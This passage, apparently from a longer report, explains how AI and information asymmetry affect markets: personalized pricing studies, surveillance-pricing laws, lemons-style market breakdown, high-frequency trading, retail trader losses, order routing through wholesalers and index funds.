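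Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not a forecast. His policy ideas, which he calls speculative, include separate markets that preserve a human fallback. He thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks.

Many firms probably have simpler advantages over their customers. If a dealership's software offers less to anyone with a large car loan, the customer is missing a fact that a newspaper article could supply. But if the software adjusts its offers to each person in ways that even the dealership cannot explain, rational customers may do no better than naive ones.

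### Who gains from personalized prices

A firm can personalize prices with far less than asymmetric understanding. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) designed personalized prices for ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job candidates. In August and September 2015, the site quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99, and doubling it reduced purchases by only about a quarter.

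Before seeing a price, each employer had answered questions about its location, the job and the benefits it offered. Dubé and Misra used machine learning to estimate from these answers how sensitive each employer was to price. They calculated that the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospective customer by 55% compared with charging $99. Personalized prices, ranging from $126 to $6,292, would add another 19%.

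Personalized prices would reduce customers' total surplus by 25% compared with charging everyone $327. But 63% of customers would pay less than $327, and these tended to be smaller employers that offered fewer benefits. The losses would fall on a minority of customers who were willing to pay high prices. ZipRecruiter's managers were reluctant to charge anyone more than $499. With prices capped at that level, customers' surplus would fall by only 2% and the site's revenue would rise by 8%.

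In a second experiment that fall, ZipRecruiter quoted some prospective customers personalized prices of up to $499 and others a flat $249. About 15% of each group bought, but the personalized prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 for the flat price. The statistical evidence for this difference is only moderate, though its size was close to the model's prediction.

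The customers who gained did so only relative to $327, a price ZipRecruiter never adopted. None of the personalized prices was below the old $99. Soon after the first experiment, the site raised its price to $249 for everyone, and compared with that, the capped personalized prices would cut customers' surplus by 11%. ZipRecruiter's most valuable finding was that customers in general would pay much more, which it could use without predicting individuals.

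A study of taxi rides in Prague also found that the power to set prices mattered more than personalization. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* (Microeconomic Insights) summarizes an analysis by Buchholz, Doval and colleagues of 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each passenger. The researchers simulated what would happen if the platform set fares and driver payments itself.

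| Simulated change | Passengers' surplus | Drivers' profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From driver bidding to platform-set fares | Down by about a third | Down about 75% | Nearly triples |
| From those fares to personalized ones | Down 2–3% | Up 13% | Up about 8% |

Personalized fares would leave 62.5% of passengers better off than the platform's uniform fares. Surplus would nearly triple for passengers sensitive to both price and waiting time, while those who cared little about either would lose about half of theirs. Buchholz and colleagues also found that charging everyone more for a faster pickup would capture much of the benefit of personalizing by waiting time, without using anyone's personal history. These results come from simulations that assume drivers would stay on the platform after a large pay cut.

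Shopping platforms have also tested different prices on different customers. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers who shopped on Instacart at the same time saw different prices for the same groceries, with gaps of up to 23% on some items. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended the tests that month. Random price tests are not personalized pricing, but ZipRecruiter used them to learn which customers would pay more.

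### What changed for Uber drivers

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In the UK, it used to take a fixed 25% of the fare. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. Fares and pay there now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on location, time and factors Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

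Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got around this by using drivers' legal right to copies of their own data. They analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Counting time spent waiting for a job, drivers earned an average of £22.20 an hour, adjusted for inflation, in the year before dynamic pricing and £19.06 in the year after it, a drop of 14%. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

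Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had said. But the median cut rose to 29%, and Uber took more than half of some fares while losing money on others. It took its largest cuts from the most expensive trips. If a platform keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34% of the total. Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving, before its other costs, than in 2020 to early 2022.

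Drivers' experience may also have lost some of its value. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay per trip in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average, but one trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024. Pay under the new system was therefore predictable to someone with pooled data from hundreds of drivers. But models trained on 2016 and 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so part of the break between 2022 and 2023 may come from changes in how Uber kept its records.

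TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that Uber disputes the findings. The drivers were volunteers and may have had more complaints than most. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers competing for work. The data still show that a platform can keep its average cut unchanged while taking more of the money, and that drivers could discover this only by combining their records. They do not show that Uber predicted how little each driver would accept.

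### The law on personalized prices

New York State passed the first law requiring businesses to post a prominent notice when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price, according to Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues (2026), in *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* reports that the law took effect on November 10, 2025, with a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation. Industry groups sued, arguing that the law forced retailers to criticize their own prices, but a federal judge dismissed the case, as MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports.

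The notice tells customers that their data affected the price but not whether it went up or down. Forced disclosure in the insurance model reveals much more, because the insurer has to publish what it knows. The notice may still prompt naive customers to compare offers. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that making people aware of how firms use their data may limit exploitation better than making the data public. However, New York's law exempts insurers.

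US lawmakers have since moved from requiring notices about what they call surveillance pricing to banning it. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop businesses from using data such as purchase history, location or income to set individual prices, though prices could still change with demand. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Penalties could reach $5,000 for an initial violation and $20,000 for each later one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

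On July 23, New Jersey's governor signed a surveillance pricing ban aimed at groceries, which ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls one of the strongest in the country. Seattle followed in October. On November 12, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It will take effect a year after it becomes law. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, quotes a consumer advocate who expects the city's ban to lead some businesses to change their prices nationwide.

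The city's ban exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty programs and student prices. This exemption could become a loophole. ZipRecruiter could have advertised a price of $499 and given most customers a personal discount, so that they paid the same as in the experiment. Whether the ban prevents this will depend largely on what regulators accept as transparent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy in August that would require disclosure in some circumstances, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress urges the FTC to go further and limit how businesses use personal data.

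Since 2022, the European Union has required sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act that could add stricter rules. A separate EU directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that affect their earnings. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law.

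### Efficiency against fairness

The efficiency case for personalized prices is that a single price excludes people who would pay more than the product costs to supply but less than the seller asks. The technology trade association CCIA argues that personalized prices work mostly as discounts for people who would otherwise not buy, and that these people often have lower incomes. It adds that many stores price below their best guess of what each customer would pay because they cannot be sure of it. But this benefit to customers depends on poor predictions. ZipRecruiter's model used the answers to a short form, and a system that knows more about each customer could set prices closer to the most they would pay.

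Sensitivity to price is also an imperfect sign of poverty. People without a car may pay whatever the nearest store charges, and someone with a sick child may not have time to compare pharmacies. A system that sets prices only by willingness to pay would charge them more.

Opponents object to different prices for the same product and to the data collection behind them. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the practice as one result of companies harvesting browsing histories and locations. But limiting the data does not always help customers. In some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, customers had less total surplus when ZipRecruiter was forbidden to use certain information than when it could use everything.

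The dispute also depends on what fairness means. Only charging everyone the same price guarantees that no customer would prefer someone else's price, but someone who cares more about the customers who benefit least from a service might accept unequal prices. When Dubé and Misra gave those customers extra weight, the 25% loss from personalized prices became a gain of 1% to 39%, depending on the weight.

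A seller that predicts willingness to pay has a reason to offer discounts to people with little money, but an employer that predicts the lowest pay each worker will accept has a reason to offer the least to those who most need the work. The TUC, the UK's federation of trade unions, objects that workers' incomes already depend on processes they cannot see or meaningfully challenge. New York's One Fair Price Act would not change that, because it covers consumer prices, not wages.

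## When people stop trading

People who deal with a better-equipped counterparty can also refuse to trade, and under the no-trade theorem they should if they have no reason to trade other than private information. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a more troubling outcome, in which people also give up trades that would have benefited both sides.

### How a market disappears

The used cars in Akerlof's example range in quality from 0 to 2, and every level is equally common. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold. But only the owners can tell how good a car is. At a price p, they offer only the cars worth p or less to them, which have an average quality of p/2. A buyer expects such a car to be worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, and won't pay p for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the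 best remaining cars then withdraw them, so no cars sell at any price.

AI could create this problem in markets that didn't have it before. Suppose a dealership's cars are each worth between $0 and $20,000 to the dealership, and 50% more to a buyer. At first, nobody can tell how much each one is worth. The average car is worth $10,000 to the dealership and $15,000 to a buyer, so every car sells at a price between the two, with an average surplus of $5,000.

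The dealership then gets an AI system that grades every car perfectly, and buyers find out. At a price of $12,000, they expect it to offer only cars it values at $12,000 or less. Those cars are worth an average of $6,000 to the dealership and $9,000 to a buyer, so buyers refuse. Unless the dealership can prove that it still sells its good cars, trade stops, and both the dealership and its customers lose their share of the surplus.

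How far the market shrinks depends on how little the worst cars are worth. If a safety test kept out all cars worth less than $2,000 to the dealership, the price could reach $6,000 and about 22% of the remaining cars could sell. If the minimum were $7,000, all the remaining cars could sell.

The outcome also depends on which side has the AI. Suppose a dealership with the same grading system buys cars from owners who cannot grade them. An owner's best asking price is $22,500, which the dealership pays only for the best quarter of the cars. More than half of the possible surplus is lost, but some trade survives because the AI picks out the best cars, which also have the most surplus to share.

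### Warranties, inspection and disclosure

The dealership has a reason to give up its advantage, since it earns nothing from cars nobody will buy. It could offer a warranty on a car that its AI values at $16,000. Covering hidden faults costs much less on a sound car than on a faulty one, so a generous warranty is evidence of quality. Akerlof notes that a guarantee also moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. The warranty is worth little if the seller may go out of business or dispute every claim.

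An independent inspection works if the buyer trusts the inspector. The car worth $16,000 to the dealership is worth $24,000 to a buyer, so a $500 inspection fee is small compared with the $8,000 surplus. In this example, the fee would exceed the surplus only for the 5% of cars worth less than $1,000 to the dealership.

The dealership could also publish its AI's grades. If it published only the best cars' grades, buyers would assume that the other cars were worse. It would then have a reason to publish the next-best grades too, and so on down to the worst car. This works only if buyers know that the grades exist, can check that they are genuine and treat a missing grade as a bad sign. Naive customers, like those who learn nothing from an insurer's menu, would not see a missing grade that way.

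When buyers can't judge quality themselves, brand names help because a disappointed customer can shop elsewhere next time, and licensing helps by setting a minimum standard. A merchant whom buyers trust to judge quality can earn up to the difference between what a car is worth to its owner and to a buyer. But Akerlof warned that institutions that solve this problem tend to be large, so power can become concentrated in them.

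A buyer's own AI agent would restore trade if it could grade the cars as well as the dealership's system. An agent that only reasons better than the buyer could reduce trade instead. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) points out that adverse selection destroys a market when buyers reason correctly about it, so perfectly rational agents could make some markets thinner. A careful agent would advise against buying any of the cars, including the $12,000 one that a careless shopper might buy at an average loss of $3,000.

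### How fast firms crowd out slow ones

Traders can also leave because their rivals have become faster. In *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011) model firms that decide whether to pay for speed. Fast firms see news before slow ones do. They also always find someone to trade with, while slow firms sometimes can't. Market makers set prices as in the Glosten–Milgrom model.

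The earlier example of a share that turns out to be worth $90 or $110 illustrates the model. Each firm has its own reason to trade, such as taxes or hedging, which makes the share worth $6 more or $6 less to it than to others. Slow firms find a counterparty three-quarters of the time. The table shows each firm's average gain before equipment costs.

| Share of firms that are fast | Ask | Slow firm's gain | Fast firm's gain |
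|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $4.50 | $10.00 for the first to become fast |
| 40% | $104 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| 69% | $106 | About $0 | About $5.00 |
| Over 69% | $110 | $0 (slow firms leave) | $3.00 |

A fast firm does better than a slow one in every row. If the equipment costs $2 per trade, every firm will therefore buy it, and each will gain $1 instead of the $4.50 it would gain if they all stayed slow. Each firm acts rationally but ignores the cost to the others, who then face worse prices.

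In practice, the equipment has a large fixed cost. When 40% of firms are fast, speed is worth $4.50 per trade, so a system that costs $900,000 a year pays for itself only at firms that make at least 200,000 trades a year. Firms that trade less stay slow, and once the ask rises above $106, even those that want the share have no reason to buy it.

Slow firms may also leave because market makers expect them to. If market makers believe that only informed firms will buy, they set the ask at $110, and slow firms stay away at that price. Biais and colleagues find that this outcome is always possible when early news matters more than firms' own reasons to trade, no matter how few firms are fast. If a slow firm's own reason were worth $12 instead of $6, it could still trade despite the fast firms' news.

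Large stock markets seem far from this point. London's average spread of about three basis points would hardly deter someone saving for retirement. People who bet on small, short-term price moves have much weaker reasons to trade and, judging by the model, should be the first to leave.

### What happened when floor traders left

The clearest case of people leaving a market is the disappearance of traders from exchange floors. By 2023, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still used floor traders, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The NYSE suspended floor trading on March 23, 2020, because of Covid-19, and began to reopen the floor on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

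*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared stocks that lost floor trading with stocks that never had it, before and after the floor closed. Spreads widened and prices became less accurate in the stocks that lost the floor. The University at Buffalo puts the rise in pricing errors at 2–6%. Roesch says floor trading helps because traders on the floor pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and because clients can let a broker use some judgment in handling an order.

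However, Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the NYSE's closing auction, which sets the day's final prices, improved without the floor. Floor brokers normally have near-exclusive access to that auction in its last ten minutes. The published version adds that price changes in the closing auction are more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, which gives no one such access. But Roesch says auction quality also worsened during the closure. People on the floor may well have improved prices during the day while their special access made the close worse.

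The closure shows what a market lost when people left, but it doesn't show why people choose to leave, because the exchange sent them home. Those sent home were also skilled professionals, while the theory predicts that the least informed will leave first.

### Who stayed and lost

Many individual investors keep trading even though they lose. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan and found that trading reduced individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year. Their total losses equaled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and half of their profits went to foreign institutions, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*.

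Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept someone else's quote. The 3.8 points also include commissions and taxes, so they overstate what individuals lost to better-informed traders. The data come from the 1990s, before high-frequency trading, so individuals lost steadily even without machines on the other side of their trades.

In India, individuals trade against firms that rely heavily on algorithms. India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI, 2024), found that 93% of individual traders in futures and options, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index, lost money over the three years to March 2024. Their losses exceeded 1.8 trillion rupees. The average loss was about 200,000 rupees (roughly $2,400). The 3.5% with the largest losses lost an average of 2.8 million rupees, which suggests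 that they account for about half of the total.

Outlook Business' *F&O Frenzy* reports that in the year to March 2024, firms trading with their own money made 330 billion rupees and foreign investors made 280 billion, before trading costs. Algorithmic trading produced 96% of the firms' profits and 97% of the foreign investors' profits. Individuals lost about 415 billion rupees, according to *SEBI's latest analysis of profits & losses in the equity derivatives segment*, and a mixed group that included companies and trusts bore most of the remaining losses.

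These figures show who won, but not whether algorithms were the reason, because the firms that use them also have more capital, better data and professional staff. Individuals also spent about 500 billion rupees on transaction costs over the three years, equivalent to more than a quarter of their total losses. About half of those costs were brokerage fees, which went to intermediaries rather than to the traders on the other side.

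The Week's *91pc of individual traders lose money in equity derivatives in FY25* (2025) reports that the number of individual traders fell by 20% in a year, though it was still 24% higher than two years earlier. Voluntary exits explain only part of the fall, because SEBI had tightened its rules in late 2024. Individual traders' net losses still grew by 41% in the year to March 2025, to about 1.06 trillion rupees, and 91% of these traders lost money.

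### Why people stay

More than 75% of India's loss-making traders continued to trade, according to TaxGuru. One common explanation is overconfidence. Traders who believe they are better than average can blame their losses on bad luck and credit their gains to skill. They can also accept that most people lose and still not expect to lose themselves. Such traders don't see the other side's willingness to trade as a warning, so the reasoning behind the no-trade theorem does not protect them.

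The loss can also be hard to see. Suppose trading costs someone 3.8 percentage points a year, and luck makes their yearly result relative to the market vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 40% of such traders would still be ahead of the market after one year, and about 21% after ten. Traders can therefore see apparent proof of their skill when they are ahead and reasonably wonder whether they were unlucky when they are behind.

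Losing to a better AI agent may be just as hard to notice. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models traded for simulated clients. When the market paid for new evidence, clients with the stronger model earned more on average, but the gap was only two thirds of the standard deviation in individual profits. If profits follow a bell curve, a client with the weaker model would still out-earn a client with the stronger one about a third of the time.

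Continuing to trade can be reasonable for a while. A beginner may have to lose money on some trades to find out whether they have any skill, and some people enjoy trading enough to accept losses. Only 1% of Indian traders made more than 100,000 rupees after costs over the three years, so the chance of a worthwhile income is small. But the possibility of a large win may attract people even when they know the odds.

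The buyers in Akerlof's model leave because they understand how the market works against them. Individual traders in Taiwan and India apparently did not understand this, or had other reasons to keep trading. Steady losses therefore seem more likely than a market collapse where people cannot easily see what they are losing. People are more likely to walk away or insist on a warranty when the other side's advantage is obvious, as it is with a car dealer.

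### Separate venues for people

Brunnermeier expects that if people cannot understand how AI agents trade, less sophisticated traders may withdraw or move to venues that exclude the agents. He therefore proposes one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. People who would otherwise stop trading could then use the slow venue.

The proposal would protect the financial system as well as slower investors. If AI trading failed, people could keep trading in the human venue, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move there. A regulator could then switch off AI trading without shutting down the whole market. Regular use of the venue would also preserve trading skills that might otherwise fade. In March 2020 the roles were reversed, and electronic trading continued without the NYSE floor.

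Splitting a market lowers liquidity because each part has fewer potential counterparties. The slow venue would also lose the fast market makers who keep spreads narrow. Races between fast firms cost London investors about 53 cents per $10,000, but Canada's message fee raised small investors' costs by about 90 cents. These figures come from different markets, but they suggest that people in a human venue could pay more in wider spreads than they saved by avoiding fast traders. Brunnermeier accepts some loss of efficiency in normal times in exchange for resilience in a crisis, and leaves open how to keep that loss small.

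In the model in *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015), offering one venue that admits fast traders and another that bans them is better than banning fast trading altogether. But the best policy for traders as a whole is a single venue with a tax on investment in speed. The tax makes each firm pay for the harm its speed does to others, while everyone keeps the benefit of trading in one place. The model does not include the risk that AI trading breaks down, which is Brunnermeier's main reason for wanting a separate venue.

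Keeping AI out would be difficult because a fast trader earns the most in a venue full of slow ones. In the example, a firm gains $3 per trade when everyone is fast but $10 when it is the only fast firm. An exchange could limit each account to a few orders a day, or admit only individuals, but it could not easily tell whether a person entering orders by hand was following an AI agent's advice. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be "AI-centaurs", half human and half machine.

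SEBI's data show that it is hard to label even past trades as human or algorithmic. *Number of Traders* puts the share of individuals who traded through algorithms at 13%, but this includes people whose brokers used an algorithm to close their positions. A strict ban on AI would also deprive people of tools that might help them catch up. And a venue without machines would still have some people who are better informed than others, as Taiwan's individual investors found in the 1990s.

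A more practical version would exclude fast trading rather than AI. Some investors already seem to prefer slower trading. According to figures that Chen and colleagues cite, the continuous market's share of trading in large stocks on Euronext Amsterdam fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025, as trading moved to the closing auction. The figures exclude firms trading on their own account. Some investors may have moved to avoid fast traders, but index funds also use the auction because they need the closing price.

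Periodic auctions may not protect slow traders from AI agents that make better use of the news. When Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market with simple artificial traders, switching from continuous trading to periodic auctions changed slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 per episode to a gain of 9.2. When Claude agents that read the news replaced the simple traders, the auctions no longer protected slow traders. That test covered only six simulated markets and used older models, but the result makes sense because auctions remove only the reward for being first.

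## Trading through brokers, wholesalers and funds

Most small investors in the United States already trade in a separate venue from professionals, though few know it. When they buy a stock through a broker's app, the order usually goes to a wholesaler, a large market maker that fills it from its own account, rather than to an exchange. The investor tends to get a better price than the exchanges quote, but doesn't choose the wholesaler and rarely finds out what another would have charged. Index funds and paid advisers can also spare people from having to outwit better-informed traders, but they make decisions on people's behalf. How well the person does then depends on whether intermediaries have to compete for the business and what the law requires of them.

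### One order, from app to wholesaler

Suppose someone uses an app to buy ten shares when the best prices on the public exchanges are $258.80 for sellers and $258.90 for buyers. The broker sends the order to one of a few wholesalers, such as Citadel Securities or Virtu Financial. The wholesaler might sell the shares at $258.87, which gives the customer a "price improvement" of three cents a share, or 30 cents in all. It hopes to buy ten shares from another customer at about $258.83 and keep the difference. It may also pay the broker for sending the order, a practice called payment for order flow. Robinhood received about a fifth of a cent per share in 2022, which would come to about two cents on this order.

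The wholesaler can offer a better price than the exchange because it knows what kind of customer is trading. In the earlier example of a share worth either $90 or $110, suppose half the buyers use apps and half are institutions, and that 5% of the app users and 35% of the institutions know the value. If they all trade on the exchange, 20% of buyers are informed and the ask is $102. If wholesalers take the app users, they can break even with an ask of $100.50. Market makers on the exchange are left with the institutions, which are better informed, and have to raise their ask to $103.50.

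App users save $1.50 a share if competition pushes wholesalers down to their break-even price. But a wholesaler that charged $103 could truthfully report a price improvement of 50 cents, even though its customers would have paid only $102 if everyone had traded in one place. The industry's usual measure of its benefits has this weakness. Global Trading's *US market makers improved retail equity pricing by $3.2bn compared with exchanges*, which covers four market makers over the year to January 2025, compares their prices with public quotes that might have been narrower if small investors' orders had gone to the exchanges.

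Small investors' orders carry less information than orders sent to exchanges. *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2023) analyzed four years of reports on US share trades. Losses to better-informed traders accounted for 36.8 basis points of the spread at wholesalers and 52.7 on exchanges. Spreads look wide because the averages weight a tiny company's shares the same as Apple's. Wholesalers' customers paid 76% of the quoted spread, while traders on exchanges paid 97%.

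Wholesalers returned 24 cents of each dollar of quoted spread to customers and paid 1 cent to brokers. They lost about 53 cents to better-informed traders, which left roughly 22 cents for other costs and profit. The reports don't show how much of that was profit. Dyhrberg and colleagues conclude that small investors would most likely be worse off on exchanges, because they would bear part of the cost of trading with better-informed institutions.

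### What happens to the public exchanges

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) points out that a wholesaler can decline orders it thinks are informed, whereas an exchange must accept every order. In the example, this costs institutions an extra $1.50 a share. *Competition for Retail Order Flow and Market Quality* (Hu and Murphy, 2023) found that spreads were wider in stocks where more trading took place inside wholesalers, especially where a few firms dominated. Two firms handled 70% of small investors' orders between 2017 and 2021. Evidence from temporary limits on trading inside wholesalers, and from wholesalers' outages during the "meme stock" frenzy, supports the view that this trading widened spreads.

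Canada tried to bring small investors' orders back to public markets. From October 2012, venues that hide their quotes had to beat the best public price, usually by at least one cent. One of these venues, where market makers filled small investors' orders, lost most of its business. Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park (2016), in *Regulating Dark Trading*, found that small investors' share of trading on one public market then rose from about 15% to 30%, and that market makers offered more shares there at the displayed prices.

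But small investors got slightly less price improvement in total, and their brokers paid higher fees. Institutions' trading costs rose too, even though the public market had more shares on offer. High-frequency traders gained, because the exchange paid them rebates for posting quotes.

### Why the same order costs more at another broker

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, tested five brokers by opening six accounts and placing 85,000 orders. They sent the same order through several accounts at the same time. Most orders were for about $100 of shares. The table leaves out commissions, which only Interactive Brokers' Pro account charged.

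| Account | Price improvement, as a share of the spread | Payment to broker per 100 shares | Cost of buying and then selling $1,000 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47% | 10 cents | $0.72 |
| E*Trade | 36% | 18 cents | $1.97 |
| Fidelity | 36% | None | $2.34 |
| Robinhood | 27% | 22 cents | $3.14 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 20% | Amount not available | $4.44 |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 19% | None | $4.62 |

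Payment for order flow explains little of the difference in trading costs between brokerage accounts. Brokers received no such payments on the most expensive account but did on the cheapest. The differences arose because the same wholesaler gave customers different prices depending on their broker. When TD Ameritrade and Robinhood sent identical orders to the same wholesaler, TD Ameritrade's price was better by 22.5% of the spread.

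Wholesalers may be pricing each broker's customers as a group. Interactive Brokers may attract better-informed traders, while Robinhood's customers may tend to buy the same shares at once, which makes it harder for a wholesaler to match buyers with sellers. Schwarz and colleagues call their evidence for this suggestive. If they are right, a beginner who opens an account with a broker popular with skilled traders gets worse prices partly because of the other customers' skill.

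The sums are small for one person but large in total. WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022) puts the five brokers' trading at $28 trillion a year, so a difference of one basis point is worth $2.8 billion a year. Prices on $100 orders may not represent all of that trading, although tests with orders up to $5,000 gave similar results.

### Whether brokers make wholesalers compete

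US brokers have a legal duty of "best execution", which means seeking the most favorable terms reasonably available for a customer's order, but a broker doesn't bear the cost of a poor price. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, extended the trading experiment to 150,000 orders and found large, lasting differences in cost between the wholesalers each broker used. Four of the six brokers hardly changed where they sent orders in response, and consistently sent more orders to the more expensive wholesalers. Sending every order to the previous month's cheapest wholesaler would have cut the share of the spread that customers paid by about a third on average.

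In early 2022, the trading firm Jane Street began to compete for Robinhood's orders, and the existing wholesalers promptly cut their charges on those orders by 14%, having apparently charged more than they needed to. Dyhrberg and colleagues found no such fall across the market, however, and costs rose for shares in small and medium-sized companies, probably because the older wholesalers lost economies of scale. They also found that brokers send more orders to cheaper wholesalers.

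Part of the disagreement comes from the data. The public reports leave out orders for fewer than 100 shares, which made up most of the experiment, and they combine the orders a wholesaler receives from all its brokers. Jane Street also started taking orders from different brokers at different times, and Robinhood was the broker most willing to move its orders. A new competitor may therefore mainly help customers whose broker is willing to switch.

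### Rules in the United States and Europe

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that trading firms compete for small investors' orders in individual auctions. Dyhrberg and colleagues warned that the auctions could hurt people who buy shares in small companies. Brokers judge a wholesaler on its prices across all stocks, so it has to offer decent prices even in shares it would rather avoid, and auctions would remove that pressure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with one for a stricter best-execution rule.

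The SEC did adopt a broader disclosure rule. Brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts now have to publish monthly reports on the prices their customers get, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Grants Exemptions for Enhanced Stock Execution Reports*. The compliance deadline was August 1, 2026. The reports include orders for fewer than 100 shares. But Huang and colleagues note that the reports still don't have to show what each wholesaler charges each broker's customers, which is where the experiments found the largest differences.

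The European Union went further and banned payment for order flow. The ban took effect in Germany in July 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Finisce l’intreccio tra broker e market maker nel trading online* (2026) reports. The German broker Trade Republic (2026) responded with a system that it says finds the best price among all relevant exchanges. BETTER FINANCE (2026), a European investors' group, says the main issue is whether customers can verify the prices they get.

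A ban on payments does not guarantee a good price, since a market maker with captive customers can overcharge them without paying anyone. *Market Making without Adverse Selection* (Charles X, 2026) describes research on savings plans, which buy a fixed amount of a fund each month. These orders carry no private information, so in the Glosten–Milgrom model they should get the best prices. But on LS Exchange, a European venue with one market maker, savings-plan purchases of exchange-traded funds cost about one basis point more than similar trades. The market maker's risk of holding unwanted shares did not explain this tiny difference.

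### Buying the whole market

Someone who buys one company's shares because they look cheap may be buying from a person who knows they aren't. An index fund avoids most such trades by holding every company in an index in proportion to its market value. If one company's share price doubles, its weight in the fund rises automatically, so the fund doesn't need to trade.

The economist William Sharpe's "arithmetic of active management" explains why index funds protect people who know little. If the market returns 7% in a year, a fund that holds all of it earns 7% before costs. All other investors together hold the same mix of shares, so as a group they also earn 7% before costs. Some of them earn more because they are better informed, but their extra gains come from others who pick shares, not from index investors.

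The protection is incomplete because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and an index fund has to follow. Swedroe's *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication* cites research by Marco Sammon and John Shim showing that this exposes funds to adverse selection by the companies. Managers who know their company well tend to sell new shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low, so the fund buys high and sells low. In an interview for Rational Reminder's *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, Sammon discusses why funds may do better if they wait before adjusting their holdings.

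Most exchange-traded funds also reveal their plans, because they follow public indexes that announce changes in advance and they make the whole trade at the closing price on the day of the change. Those trades cost about 67 basis points, or $67 per $10,000, three times as much as institutional trades of similar size. Funds that conceal what they will trade or when roughly halve that cost. Less predictable trading could save investors about 9.6 basis points a year, roughly two thirds of the management fee. Uninformed savers would therefore also benefit from hiding their trades, as Kyle's insider does among other traders' orders.

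Funds that track the S&P 500 alone held about 7% of the value of its companies by the early 2020s, up from almost nothing in the 1980s. Funds that track other indexes hold more. Savers in these funds give up their votes at company meetings, because the fund owns the shares and its manager normally votes them. By the late 2010s, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of all votes at S&P 500 companies. Some managers now let investors choose among a few voting policies, but few savers are likely to follow how the policies are applied.

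A fund manager has little financial reason to vote carefully. Suppose research into a company's plans would raise the value of a fund's holding by $1 million. Savers would gain nearly all of that, while a manager charging 0.05% a year would collect an extra $500 a year. Low fees attract savers to index funds but leave managers little money to supervise the companies the funds own.

### Paying for advice

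Index funds are fairly easy to compare, since two funds that track the same index own the same shares and publish their fees. But many people never compare them, because an employer or adviser chooses for them. In 2019 the median US workplace retirement plan charged about 0.4% a year, or $200 on savings of $50,000. A saver who bought Vanguard index funds covering the same types of investment would have paid less than a quarter of that, and the more expensive plans don't seem to have performed better.

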